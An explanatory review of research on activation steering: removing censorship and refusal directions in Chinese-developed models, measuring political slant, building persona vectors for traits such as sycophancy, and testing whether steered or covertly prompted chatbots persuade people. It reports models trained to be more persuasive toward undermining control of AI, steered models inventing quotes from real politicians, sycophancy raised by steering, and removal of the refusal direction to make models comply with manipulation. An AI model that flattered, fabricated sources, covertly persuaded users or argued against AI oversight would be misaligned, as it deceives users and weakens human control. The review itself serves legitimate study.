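The censored models could often identify their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues showed the larger model its answers as if another model had written them, it separated the truthful from the untruthful with 86.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4.1 mini. Censorship training had evidently changed the model's answers without erasing what it had learned about these subjects.

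Prompting recovered facts as well as steering did. Filling the larger model's prompt with truthful answers to unrelated questions recovered 85.9% of the facts, and the same approach raised recovery in a full-size DeepSeek-R1 model from 26.1% to 92.0%. Casademunt and colleagues did not try steering on models of that size because of the hardware required. A user who only wants the facts may therefore not need access to a model's activations. But none of the methods the researchers tried removed all the false answers.

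Steering can also fail completely. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) reports a small test on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, in which steering with 30 combinations of layer and strength recovered none of five facts. Because the test used so few facts and a model without chat training, it is weak evidence of how often steering would fail this way elsewhere.

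Censorship may return after it has been lifted. The AI company Perplexity fine-tuned a version of DeepSeek-R1 to remove its political censorship, and found none left on its own benchmark. Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version discussed the censored subjects, but again refused to discuss some of them when they ran it in a compressed form that stores each weight less precisely.

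## Can steering change a model's viewpoint while it keeps answering?

A model can answer every question and still favour one side. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, for example, it may repeat the Chinese government's account instead of refusing. This slanted answering usually comes from training. The slant is in the weights, so every user gets it without anyone changing the model's activations. Some papers call it "narrative steering", which is easily confused with activation steering.

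Researchers have measured trained-in slant in many Chinese-developed models. There is less evidence that activation steering can add or remove a slant, and most of it comes from small models.

### Recognising a sensitive subject and acting on it

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, published in March 2026, Greg Frank of MACE AI studied nine open-weight models from five developers. Frank separates detection (whether a model's activations distinguish politically sensitive subjects from others) from routing (what the model has learned to do in response, such as refuse, evade, give the official account or answer).

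Frank tested detection with linear probes, classifiers that draw a flat boundary through activation space. In all nine models, the probes perfectly separated 24 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government from 24 matched questions on other subjects. This is weak evidence that the probes detected political sensitivity, because in Qwen3-8B they also separated food from technology perfectly, and succeeded even when the labels were shuffled at random. Each Qwen3-8B activation contains 4,096 numbers and there were only 48 questions, so a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups.

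A better test is to train the probe on five sensitive subjects and try it on a sixth. At the best layer, accuracy was 94% to 100% in the eight models tested this way, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50% on unseen questions. The models therefore seem to have a general representation of political sensitivity.

They act on it in very different ways. Human reviewers sorted 128 answers to sensitive questions in Chinese, 32 from each of four models. An answer could belong to more than one category.

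| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Phi-4-mini is from Microsoft and the others are from Chinese developers, so a Chinese origin does not by itself determine how a model answers. The language of the question also matters. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from the same developer as GLM-4, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately and in detail in English. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, even though it had given the facts in English.

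Frank offers Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, as a case of detection without any censorship. This example is less convincing because the main evidence is that Yi almost never refuses, and Frank also concludes that refusal rates don't show whether answers are slanted.

### What happened when Frank removed the political direction

Frank then found a political direction in four models by difference in means and changed the activations to

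h′ = h − α(h·v)v

With α at 1, this is ordinary directional ablation, which removes the component along v. In general, it leaves (1 − α) times the original component, so an α above 1 reverses the sign. At an α of 5, for example, a component of 2 becomes −8. Every α in the main Qwen3-8B experiment was above 1, so those results come from reversing the political signal rather than just erasing it.

According to the abstract, the intervention "eliminates censorship and produces accurate factual output in most models tested", but the results are much weaker for a panel of models that excludes Qwen3-8B. Each column covers 32 answers.

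| Type of answer | No change | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% | 43.8% |
| Partly factual | 15.6% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| Evasive | 18.8% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Confabulated | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.2% |

The number of accurate answers rose from 15 (46.9%) to 17 (53.1%), which could easily be chance. Four answers were still evasive. With the political direction removed, 75% of answers were at least partly factual. Removing the safety direction, which was found from harmful and harmless requests, gave a similar share (78%). The panel's results therefore give little reason to think that the political direction in particular was suppressing factual answers.

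There was also little refusal to remove, since before the change DeepSeek-R1 refused 2 of 48 questions, Phi-4-mini refused 3 and GLM-4 refused 5. The removal tests used English questions, whereas the strongest slant appeared in Chinese.

Qwen3-8B refused more often. Removing its political direction stopped the refusals, but the model began describing the wrong events, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen and Waterloo instead of the Hundred Flowers campaign of the 1950s. The paper's text gives 72% as the share of responses with wrong events or dates, but its breakdown of 96 responses lists 39% with wrong events and 20% with wrong dates, or 59% together. The total reaches about 72% only if it includes the 14% that lost the subject altogether. Another 19% were incoherent, and 1% were accurate.

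Frank's explanation is that this model's political direction also carries knowledge of the subject. Removing the signal for "this is about Tiananmen" would then also remove the facts that the event happened in China in 1989 and involved students, and the model substitutes another famous event. Removing the safety direction produced no wrong events, which supports this explanation, but it also produced no fully accurate answers, and 35% of responses were still refusals. The strength of the intervention may also contribute, since the 96 responses came from a range of strengths and the highest made the model's output less coherent in general. Casademunt and colleagues saw a milder form of the same problem in their smaller abliterated Qwen3 model.

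The Qwen3-8B test used some of the same questions to choose the intervention's strength and to measure its effect. Frank repeated the test with separate questions and considers the problem solved. But the model answered all ten new questions before any intervention, so the repeat could not show that the intervention removes refusals.

Political and safety directions were nearly perpendicular in four of the five models compared, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.07 at nearly every layer. In GLM-4, the similarity reached 0.93 with one set of political questions but 0.16 with a broader set. This is some evidence against a single mechanism for both kinds of refusal, though perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent.

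A follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), looked for the parts of a model that turn detection into refusal. In three small models, it found an attention head partway through the network that acts as a trigger, and later heads that strengthen the signal. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the trigger weakened the signal from five of six later heads. But Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 test requests after its trigger was disabled, and changing 26 heads only reduced the refusals to 18. The study is about refusal, and Frank describes its finer answer categories, including slanted answers, as exploratory. Nobody has yet found a comparable trigger for slanted answers.

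### From refusals to slanted answers

Frank's evidence that newer models in Alibaba's Qwen family refuse less but slant their answers more comes from a small test. Frank asked four Qwen models 16 sensitive questions in Chinese and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score every answer that was not a refusal, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda).

| Model | Released | Refused | Average slant |
|---|---|---|---|
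| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

All the models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University. Qwen3.5 is the most slanted of these models by this measure, but a test that counts only refusals would rate it the least censored.

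The drop from 25% to zero represents four fewer refusals, and the rate rose before it fell. Another part of the same study shows how misleading small samples can be. Frank compared how often 46 models censored questions about China and matching questions about the West, first with eight questions of each kind and then with 32. The gap for Moonshot's Kimi K2 shrank from 88 percentage points to 9. Baidu's ERNIE went from censoring questions about the West more often, by 50 points, to censoring questions about China more often, by 74 points. Only four of the 38 models with usable results had a gap of more than 20 points in the larger test. The steering test used 16 questions, which is closer to the smaller sample than to the larger one.

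The AI judge, Gemini, is another weakness. Of 96 answers from altered models, it labelled 45% as politically evasive, while a human reviewer labelled 16%. Gemini often counted incomplete answers as politically evasive, so it may have inflated the slant scores too. The slant itself is probably real, since human reviewers called 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers propaganda.

A much larger study, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, found the same pattern in models that accept images. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted seven Chinese models and two others with pictures and text about topics such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and Hong Kong, and collected 21,708 responses. They counted a response as slanted if it advanced the Chinese government's official narrative, and scored refusal separately. Each Qwen model below gave 2,412 responses.

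| Model | Refused | Slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The answers also got longer, from a typical 203 characters in the oldest model to 806 in the newest. Most slanted answers substituted one description for another, such as calling a column of tanks a military parade or a detention facility a vocational training centre. A search for refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the slanted answers.

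Here the AI judges erred in the opposite direction from Frank's. Compared with the majority view of three human experts, the main judge was usually right when it called an answer slanted, but it missed more than half of the slanted answers, so the true rates may be higher. The experts themselves often disagreed about what counts as slanted, with an agreement score of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. Four generations are also too few to establish a trend. If the four models were ordered at random, 2 of the 24 possible orders would show an unbroken rise or fall. The models also differ in size and design, so changes in censorship training may not be the only cause of the differences between them.

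The rate of slanted answers depended heavily on the form of the question. When Yang and colleagues named a subject in text, 36.5% of answers were slanted, compared with 9.8% when they showed a picture of it. This may be because a model can't slant its answer about a person or event it doesn't recognise. Writing the prompt in Chinese instead of English raised the rate from 7.1% to 18.7% in the Chinese models and from 1.6% to 6.4% in the two non-Chinese models, Pixtral and Llama 3.2. The rise in the non-Chinese models suggests that some of the slant comes from Chinese-language text in the training data rather than from deliberate censorship.

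Whether or not the slant was deliberate, Chinese models differed from the others mainly on sensitive subjects. They slanted 18.4% of their answers about sensitive images, compared with 5.9% for the other models. On politically harmless images, the figures were 3.5% and 0.4%. With only two non-Chinese models, the overall difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and its size depended on which AI judged the answers.

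The evasive answers that Liu and colleagues found in Chinese are not the same as propaganda, but they also lower the refusal count. The increase in the refusal rate for requests set in China was 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English, partly because the models evaded requests instead of refusing them.

### Finding a political direction

To steer a model's politics, researchers first need a direction that represents political views. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) used a standard political science measure that scores American politicians from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) based on how they vote. They asked three models with about 7 billion parameters each to write a statement as each of 552 politicians, then trained a linear probe on every attention head to predict the politician's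 score.

The best probes' predictions correlated at about 0.85 with the real scores of politicians left out of training. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15, and more complex classifiers did no better than linear ones. So in these models, a straight line from liberal to conservative captures much of what the activations represent about a politician's views.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress instead of their voting records. When asked which party a tweet's author belonged to, the model was right 64.4% of the time. A direction found by training a probe on the model's activations was much more informative. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic tweet, it would rank them correctly 94.5% of the time. A direction found by difference in means would do so only 71.5% of the time, so the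 most common way of finding a steering vector may work poorly for party politics.

### How far does the stance move?

Kim and colleagues used the steering method that Li and colleagues had applied to truthfulness, but took the directions from their own probes. A positive strength pushes towards conservative views and a negative one towards liberal views. The researchers generated 1,134 short essays on nine issues and had GPT-4o rate each on a seven-point scale. On a sample of the essays, GPT-4o's ratings were very close to the average ratings of ten people with a mix of political views.

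Steering shifted the essays from all three models in the intended direction. The correlation between steering strength and political slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. A correlation of 1 would mean that stronger steering always produced a more conservative essay. These effects are moderate, so a single essay could easily fail to follow the steering. Essays on immigration and abortion shifted most reliably, and those on free speech and trust in science least reliably. Without steering, the average essay from every model was somewhat liberal.

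Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports experiments on a larger commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and political ideology. Strengthening a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers to multiple-choice questions by 50%, and strengthening one for left-wing ideologies reduced that share by 47%. These figures seem to be percentage points, because Anthropic also describes a fall in anti-immigration answers from 25% to nearly zero as a fall of 25%. The effects are large, but choosing between fixed answers is a much simpler task than writing an essay.

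Tam gave the model 150 unfinished sentences on subjects such as health care and taxes. The model wrote that Medicare for All, a proposal for government health insurance, would give every American comprehensive cover when steered to the left, and that it would be "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered to the right. Its predictions about a $15 minimum wage also reversed. But Tam doesn't count how often this happened, and only two of the five detailed examples are clear reversals. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way it was steered. When steered to the right on adding judges to the Supreme Court, it called the idea "a power grab by Trump" and then said that it would be constitutional.

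A steering direction that adds a slant may not be able to remove one. In Qwen3-8B, the features for Chinese Communist Party narratives had a clear effect only when researchers amplified them.

### What else changes with the stance

Kim and colleagues found that steering beyond a certain strength made essays incoherent or incomplete. Anthropic found a range of steering strengths, the same for all 29 features, that had little effect on the model's general knowledge. Outside this range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model became unusable. The large changes in answers about abortion happened within this range, so steering that changes a model's viewpoint may not reduce its abilities enough for anyone to notice.

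Steering one opinion can also shift others. In Claude 3 Sonnet, strengthening the anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while strengthening a feature that responded to immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Anthropic points out that researchers label a feature by the text that activates it, so they can't infer from the label what the model will do when they strengthen the feature.

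Tam found that the partisan direction affected answers to some questions with no explicit political content. Asked for the best places to move to in the United States, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered to the left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered to the right. Its advice about cars and home energy did not change along partisan lines. A user asking where to live would have no reason to suspect that politics had affected the answer.

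The steered model also made up evidence. It attributed statements to real politicians, doctors and commentators, usually from the side it was steered towards, and Tam could not trace the statements to them. In one case, it claimed that a Republican congressman had predicted a tax increase of a specific size. This is more harmful than a change of tone, because a named source makes a claim more believable. But steering may not be the whole cause. The model also invented a newspaper byline when Tam removed the partisan direction, and the detailed examples do not show how the unaltered model answered.

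Steering can also change the length of an answer. On gun control and climate change in particular, Kim and colleagues got longer essays when they steered the model left than when they steered it right. A reader comparing the two might find the liberal case better developed, whether or not the operator intended it.

### Does a political direction work on other subjects?

Kim's probes were trained only on politicians, but they also worked on news outlets. When the models wrote statements as 400 American outlets, the probes' predictions correlated with independent ratings of the outlets' politics at between 0.72 and 0.80. Steering also worked on two subjects that arose after Llama 2's training data ended, the ADVANCE Act and the 2023 United Auto Workers strike, so an operator would not need a new vector for every news story.

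In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered a model along directions found from the same voting scores. The directions carried over well to detecting political bias in text but less well to simulating how people would vote, and they affected liberal and conservative outputs unevenly. Zhang concludes that models represent political ideology in several partly separate ways, which would explain why one direction cannot control everything a model does with politics.

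Political directions can work in more than one language. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed seven models in 14 languages and found that changing the outputs of selected attention heads moved their stance in several languages. Their stance before steering varied by language, and their answers were most left-wing and libertarian in English. The same steering could therefore leave a model with different political positions depending on the user's language.

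Censorship directions seem to be narrower. In Qwen3-8B, a direction made from questions about Tiananmen removed nearly all refusals on that subject, but one made from questions on eight subjects only cut refusals on a broader set from 23.6% to about 18.4%. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4, refusals barely changed, going from 5 of 48 to 4 of 48, so an operator would have to find a separate direction for each model.

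### Steering towards neutrality

The same methods can reduce a political lean. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, measured models with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places answers on a left–right economic scale and a libertarian–authoritarian social scale. They covered 33 languages and found that the same statement drew different political answers in different languages. They then aligned each language's activations with the English ones, so that one steering vector could serve them all, and varied its strength with the model's confidence:

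γ = γ_max(1 − u)

Here u measures how undecided the model is about the next token, from 0 (certain) to 1 (every token equally likely), and γ_max is the maximum strength. The method therefore corrects confident answers strongly and hardly changes uncertain ones. It reduced the political lean of both models tested with little loss of fluency, and the reduction was larger in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model than in Mistral 7B.

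In their published equations, Nadeem and colleagues define the steering vector as neutral activations minus biased ones and then subtract it, which would push the model away from neutrality. This is presumably a misprint, since the measured lean went down, but it shows how easily such a tool could increase bias instead.

Someone also has to decide what neutral means. Moving a model towards the centre of the Political Compass Test makes it moderate by that questionnaire's standards, but not necessarily accurate or fair. Anthropic faced the same problem with a feature for political neutrality. Strengthening the feature raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic counts as neutral because it is an even split.

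Removing a partisan direction doesn't guarantee neutrality either. In Tam's tests, removing one turned a description of Senator Bernie Sanders into a plain biography, but the model still generated claims that Medicare for All was a step back for patients and that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. The remaining slant may lie along other directions, or later layers may restore what the intervention removed.

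Results on social bias are mixed too. Steering with Anthropic's feature for multiple perspectives lowered an overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, while accuracy held steady. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, concluded that features may help identify when a model relies improperly on patients' demographics, but that steering with them was only marginally useful for reducing bias in realistic medical tasks.

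### Has any operator done this in a public product?

No operator is publicly known to have used activation steering to change a product's political stance. The slanted answers that Frank and Yang's group measured came from models as released, without activation steering. Golden Gate Claude was a public demonstration about a bridge, and the hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 concerned requests about building AI models.

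Kim and colleagues warned that companies could use their steering method to "deliver intentionally biased LLM outputs" without any public discussion of fairness. An operator could find the steering direction using only public data, such as voting records or tweets.

An operator who wanted a slanted product might use prompts instead of steering. In a limited comparison, Anthropic found that prompts changed answers on abortion and immigration about as effectively as steering features did, with similar side effects. The main attraction of steering would be its secrecy, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no operator has tried it.

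## Does steering make a model more persuasive, and would people be moved?

A model can slant its answers without changing anyone's mind. For steering to influence people, it would have to make the model's writing more persuasive, and readers would have to respond to that writing. Researchers have mostly tested these two steps separately. They have steered flattery, empathy and negotiating style in several models, and experiments with thousands of people show that chatbots can shift opinions. But those chatbots were following written instructions rather than being steered. No known published experiment has measured whether activation steering makes a model's arguments more convincing to people.

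### How a description becomes a persona vector

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Earlier researchers often wrote their contrasting examples by hand. The persona vector method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary words, as *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) and *PERSONA* (2026) explain:

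1. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposing instructions, one asking for the trait and one asking for its opposite. It also writes test questions and a scoring guide.
2. The target model answers every question under both instructions. Five pairs and 20 questions, for example, would give 100 comparisons.
3. Difference in means turns the answers into a vector.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the method to 53 traits, averaging each answer's activations over all its tokens before taking the difference. Developers can add the resulting vector to strengthen a trait, subtract it to weaken the trait, or use it to monitor a model without changing it. If the activations move further along a flattery vector during a conversation, the model is probably becoming more flattering.

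A fourth use is preventative steering. Developers add the flattery vector while they fine-tune a model on data that might teach it to flatter, and remove the vector after training. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. Chen and Arditi recommended this method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also tested three models on three safety benchmarks and found that the method still changed how the models refused requests, by an amount that depended on the trait.

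### How much does steering change flattery?

Steering can greatly reduce sycophancy. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering reduced it in all 30 combinations of model and test. In one of them, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were sycophantic fell from 76.5% to 24.3%. The models that started out most sycophantic usually improved most, and the three best all ended at about 25%.

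The vector doesn't even have to be about flattery. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, took ready-made vectors for three roles (Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate) and compared them with a vector built from about 2,000 examples of sycophancy. The models saw a user's opinion on a philosophical question and chose between agreeing and disagreeing. The researchers measured

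sycophancy = log p(answer that agrees with the user) − log p(the other answer)

On average, the role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the purpose-built vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. In Qwen, however, random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy, so some of the effect there may come from disturbing the model rather than from making it more sceptical.

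Increasing flattery, which would matter more to a manipulator, was harder. Vectors for agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper didn't reliably make either model more sycophantic, although Qwen already agreed with the user 84% of the time, so its score had little room to rise. Panickssery and colleagues found something similar in Llama 2, where adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average score. Other vectors can increase sycophancy, though. When researchers used steering to vary how much Llama 3.1 70B sought friendship with its users, its sycophancy score ranged from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest.

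Flattery is also different from persuasion. A model has to argue to change a user's mind, but a sycophantic model endorses what the user already thinks, so it is more likely to entrench an opinion than to reverse it.

### Does steering make a model argue?

*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering would make Qwen2.5-7B try to persuade people without being told to. Simulated users doubted a claim, and an AI judge decided whether the model tried to talk them into it. The 600 claims ranged from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and calls for violence.

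Persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination gave the model the expected character but didn't reliably make it more persuasive. The hallucination vector raised attempts to promote conspiracy theories from 24% to 28%, while attempts to promote several other kinds of claim fell slightly. The researchers then built a vector for persuasion itself using examples from the same benchmark, which should have given steering its best chance of working, but the results were similar.

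Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers trained one copy of the model on "evil" answers and another on honest arguments about harmless subjects.

| Kind of claim | Original model | Trained on "evil" answers | Trained on harmless persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Undermining control of AI | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0% | 82% | 4% |

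This is evidence against using steering to make a model more persuasive, but it comes from one small model. The test also counted only arguments in favour of the stated claim, so a model that argued forcefully against the claim would have scored zero. And it measured attempts to persuade, which may not succeed.

### Tone, tailoring and advertising

Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards empathy and towards better negotiating. They looked for the layers and tokens that most influenced each behaviour, then added a difference-in-means vector only there. Three people rated the empathetic replies on a five-point scale. Replies with targeted steering averaged 3.53, compared with 2.76 when the researchers applied the vector everywhere, 2.54 with no steering and 2.20 with a prompt.

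The prompt used for comparison did worse than no prompt at all, so this doesn't show that steering beats good instructions. Each average came from 10 to 46 replies, and none of the differences in longer conversations was statistically significant. The raters judged the quality of the writing, not whether it persuaded them, and the model negotiated with another language model.

Steering may be good at giving a model some persuasive qualities, such as a warm or confident tone, but poor at giving it a complicated role to play. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting on both kinds of task. Steering scored 90.8 on expressing personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting. On imitating public figures, which requires knowledge about them, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1.

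*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) uses linear probes on a model's activations to identify the rhetorical tactic in use, the listener's personality and whether the persuasion worked. But a direction that detects something well may work poorly for steering it, as happened with made-up names, so these probes don't show that anyone can switch a tactic on.

Steering can tailor a model's messages to a user, but tailoring may not make them more persuasive. In *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), stronger steering made models express a user's preferences more strongly, until the quality of the text suffered. *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) compared customised AI messages with a single generic one. All the messages changed attitudes, but customisation added little.

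Advertisers have an obvious interest in all this, and *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI products. The nearest thing to advertising by steering is AdSteer, a system that Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdSteer*, designed to work product names into a chatbot's answers. It changes the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens:

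new score = old score + Λα, for tokens that continue the product's name

Here α is the strength of the push and Λ is a factor that shrinks as the push goes on. AdSteer uses the model's last-layer activation to help decide how hard to push, but it doesn't change the activation, so it is not activation steering. The push begins only after the model has started to write a sponsored name on its own.

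AdSteer scored 14.1% higher on average than the strongest rival methods on an advertising benchmark, but the score does not measure whether people would buy the products. No system is publicly known to promote products through activation steering, although the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration shows that a single feature can make a model keep returning to one subject.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

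Chatbots that try to persuade people often succeed when those people have agreed to discuss the subject. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading commercial models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the political experiments, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. The models had instructions to persuade by providing information.

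The human opponents included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the humans did. In a charity fundraising test, AI raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers.

The models seem to have won by giving more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. A steering vector can't add facts that a model hasn't learned. At most, it could make the model use more of the facts it has, which a prompt already does well.

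Facts may matter less when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used chatbots to persuade people to sign real petitions and give to charity. It found sizeable effects, but no evidence that providing information caused them. Success at changing attitudes also didn't predict success at changing behaviour. Tone could play a larger part in persuading people to act, but the experiments don't establish that it does.

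Persuasiveness also varies by model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments, with 19,145 participants in total, in which seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### What happens when the persuasion is hidden?

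All those participants had sat down to talk about a particular subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of a biased assistant in everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited registered voters from three US states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks.

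One group used a chatbot whose hidden system prompt told it to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject would come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers ran a smaller test in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or secretly in favour of social media. They measured every shift in opinion in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions normally vary.

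| What participants experienced | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden argument about basic income | 0.034 |
| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 |
| A discussion of social media with a slanted chatbot | 0.168 |

In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have moved the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point effect cannot be distinguished from zero, because its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

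The hidden arguments often failed to reach people. Velez and colleagues had picked basic income because it fits into conversations about work and money, and they later added news stories and suggested questions to create more openings. Even so, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned. The mentions were also short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Among people who received a hidden argument, the estimated effect was 0.068, about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

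Secrecy alone doesn't explain the weak result. The social media chatbot was secretly slanted too, and its effect was five times as large and still measurable three weeks later. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral dilemmas with a chatbot prompted to change their judgements. Their judgements shifted without their realising what it was doing, and the shift grew over the next two weeks. The sample was small, but both results suggest that hidden persuasion can work when the whole conversation is about the subject.

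### The closest test of a steered model

One large experiment exposed people to a model steered through its activations, though it was designed to study companionship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 70B to act more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. At the most eager settings, it joked, showed emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own.

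They trained the vector instead of using difference in means. For each message they had a relationship-seeking reply s and a relationship-avoiding reply a, and they looked for the vector v that minimises the average of

−log σ(dβ[log(P(s | h + dv) / P(s | h)) − log(P(a | h + dv) / P(a | h))])

P(s | h) is the unsteered model's probability of giving the warm reply, and P(s | h + dv) is that probability after steering. The sign d is 1 half the time and −1 otherwise, σ is the logistic function, and β limits how far the model departs from its usual behaviour. Adding the resulting vector makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold replies more likely.

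The experiment involved 3,534 British adults. 2,028 signed up to talk to the model every weekday for four weeks, and the rest had a single session. Averaged over the four weeks, people who talked to a relationship-seeking model rated it 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than people who talked to a relationship-avoiding one. The gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to about 4 in the twentieth. They were also sadder to see the conversations end, by 6 points, and saw the model as more of a friend, by 14.5 points, but did not find it more helpful. The moderately warm version generally had the largest effects.

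People who used a relationship-seeking model also ended up 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI systems are really conscious, though a single session had no clear effect. These figures compare warm steering with cold steering, so they overstate the effect of either one compared with an ordinary chatbot. But they show that a steered model can change what people believe, even though the researchers trained the vector to produce warmth and not to argue for anything.

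Steering a model's manner also avoids the main obstacle in the basic income experiment, where the chatbot had to wait for a suitable opening. Warmth can affect every reply on any subject. In Kirk's experiment, warmth produced attachment and changed people's views of AI, but it is unknown whether those effects would make people easier to persuade about politics.

Kirk's team has data that could help answer this question. Some participants debated British policy with the steered models, which always argued in favour, and rated their support before and after. In other tasks, people discussed moral dilemmas and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The team held back the results on influence for a separate paper. Those results should show whether a warmer model is more persuasive, though that is not quite the same as testing a vector designed for persuasion.

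### What would steering add to a good prompt?

Making a model persuasive takes more work with steering than with prompting. Anyone can write a persuasive prompt in minutes and use it with the best commercial models, whereas steering requires access to the model's activations, a steering vector and some trial and error to set its strength. Someone with that access can usually fine-tune the model too, and there is better evidence that training makes models more persuasive. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, the speaker reported that further training had made small open models as persuasive as the leading ones.

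Concealment is a stronger reason to steer, since a vector leaves no written instruction for a user to extract. But users could still notice the bias. Participants in the basic income experiment couldn't see the system prompt, but they still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less keen to keep using it. Bias that people notice may also persuade them less, according to research by DiGiuseppe and Robison that Velez's team cites. An operator who steered a model to push harder would risk the same reactions.

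Steering might also get a model to manipulate people when it would otherwise refuse, because removing the refusal direction makes many models more compliant. This probably wouldn't be needed often. Chang's group cites earlier tests in which open and closed models frequently tried to persuade people of harmful claims when simply told to.

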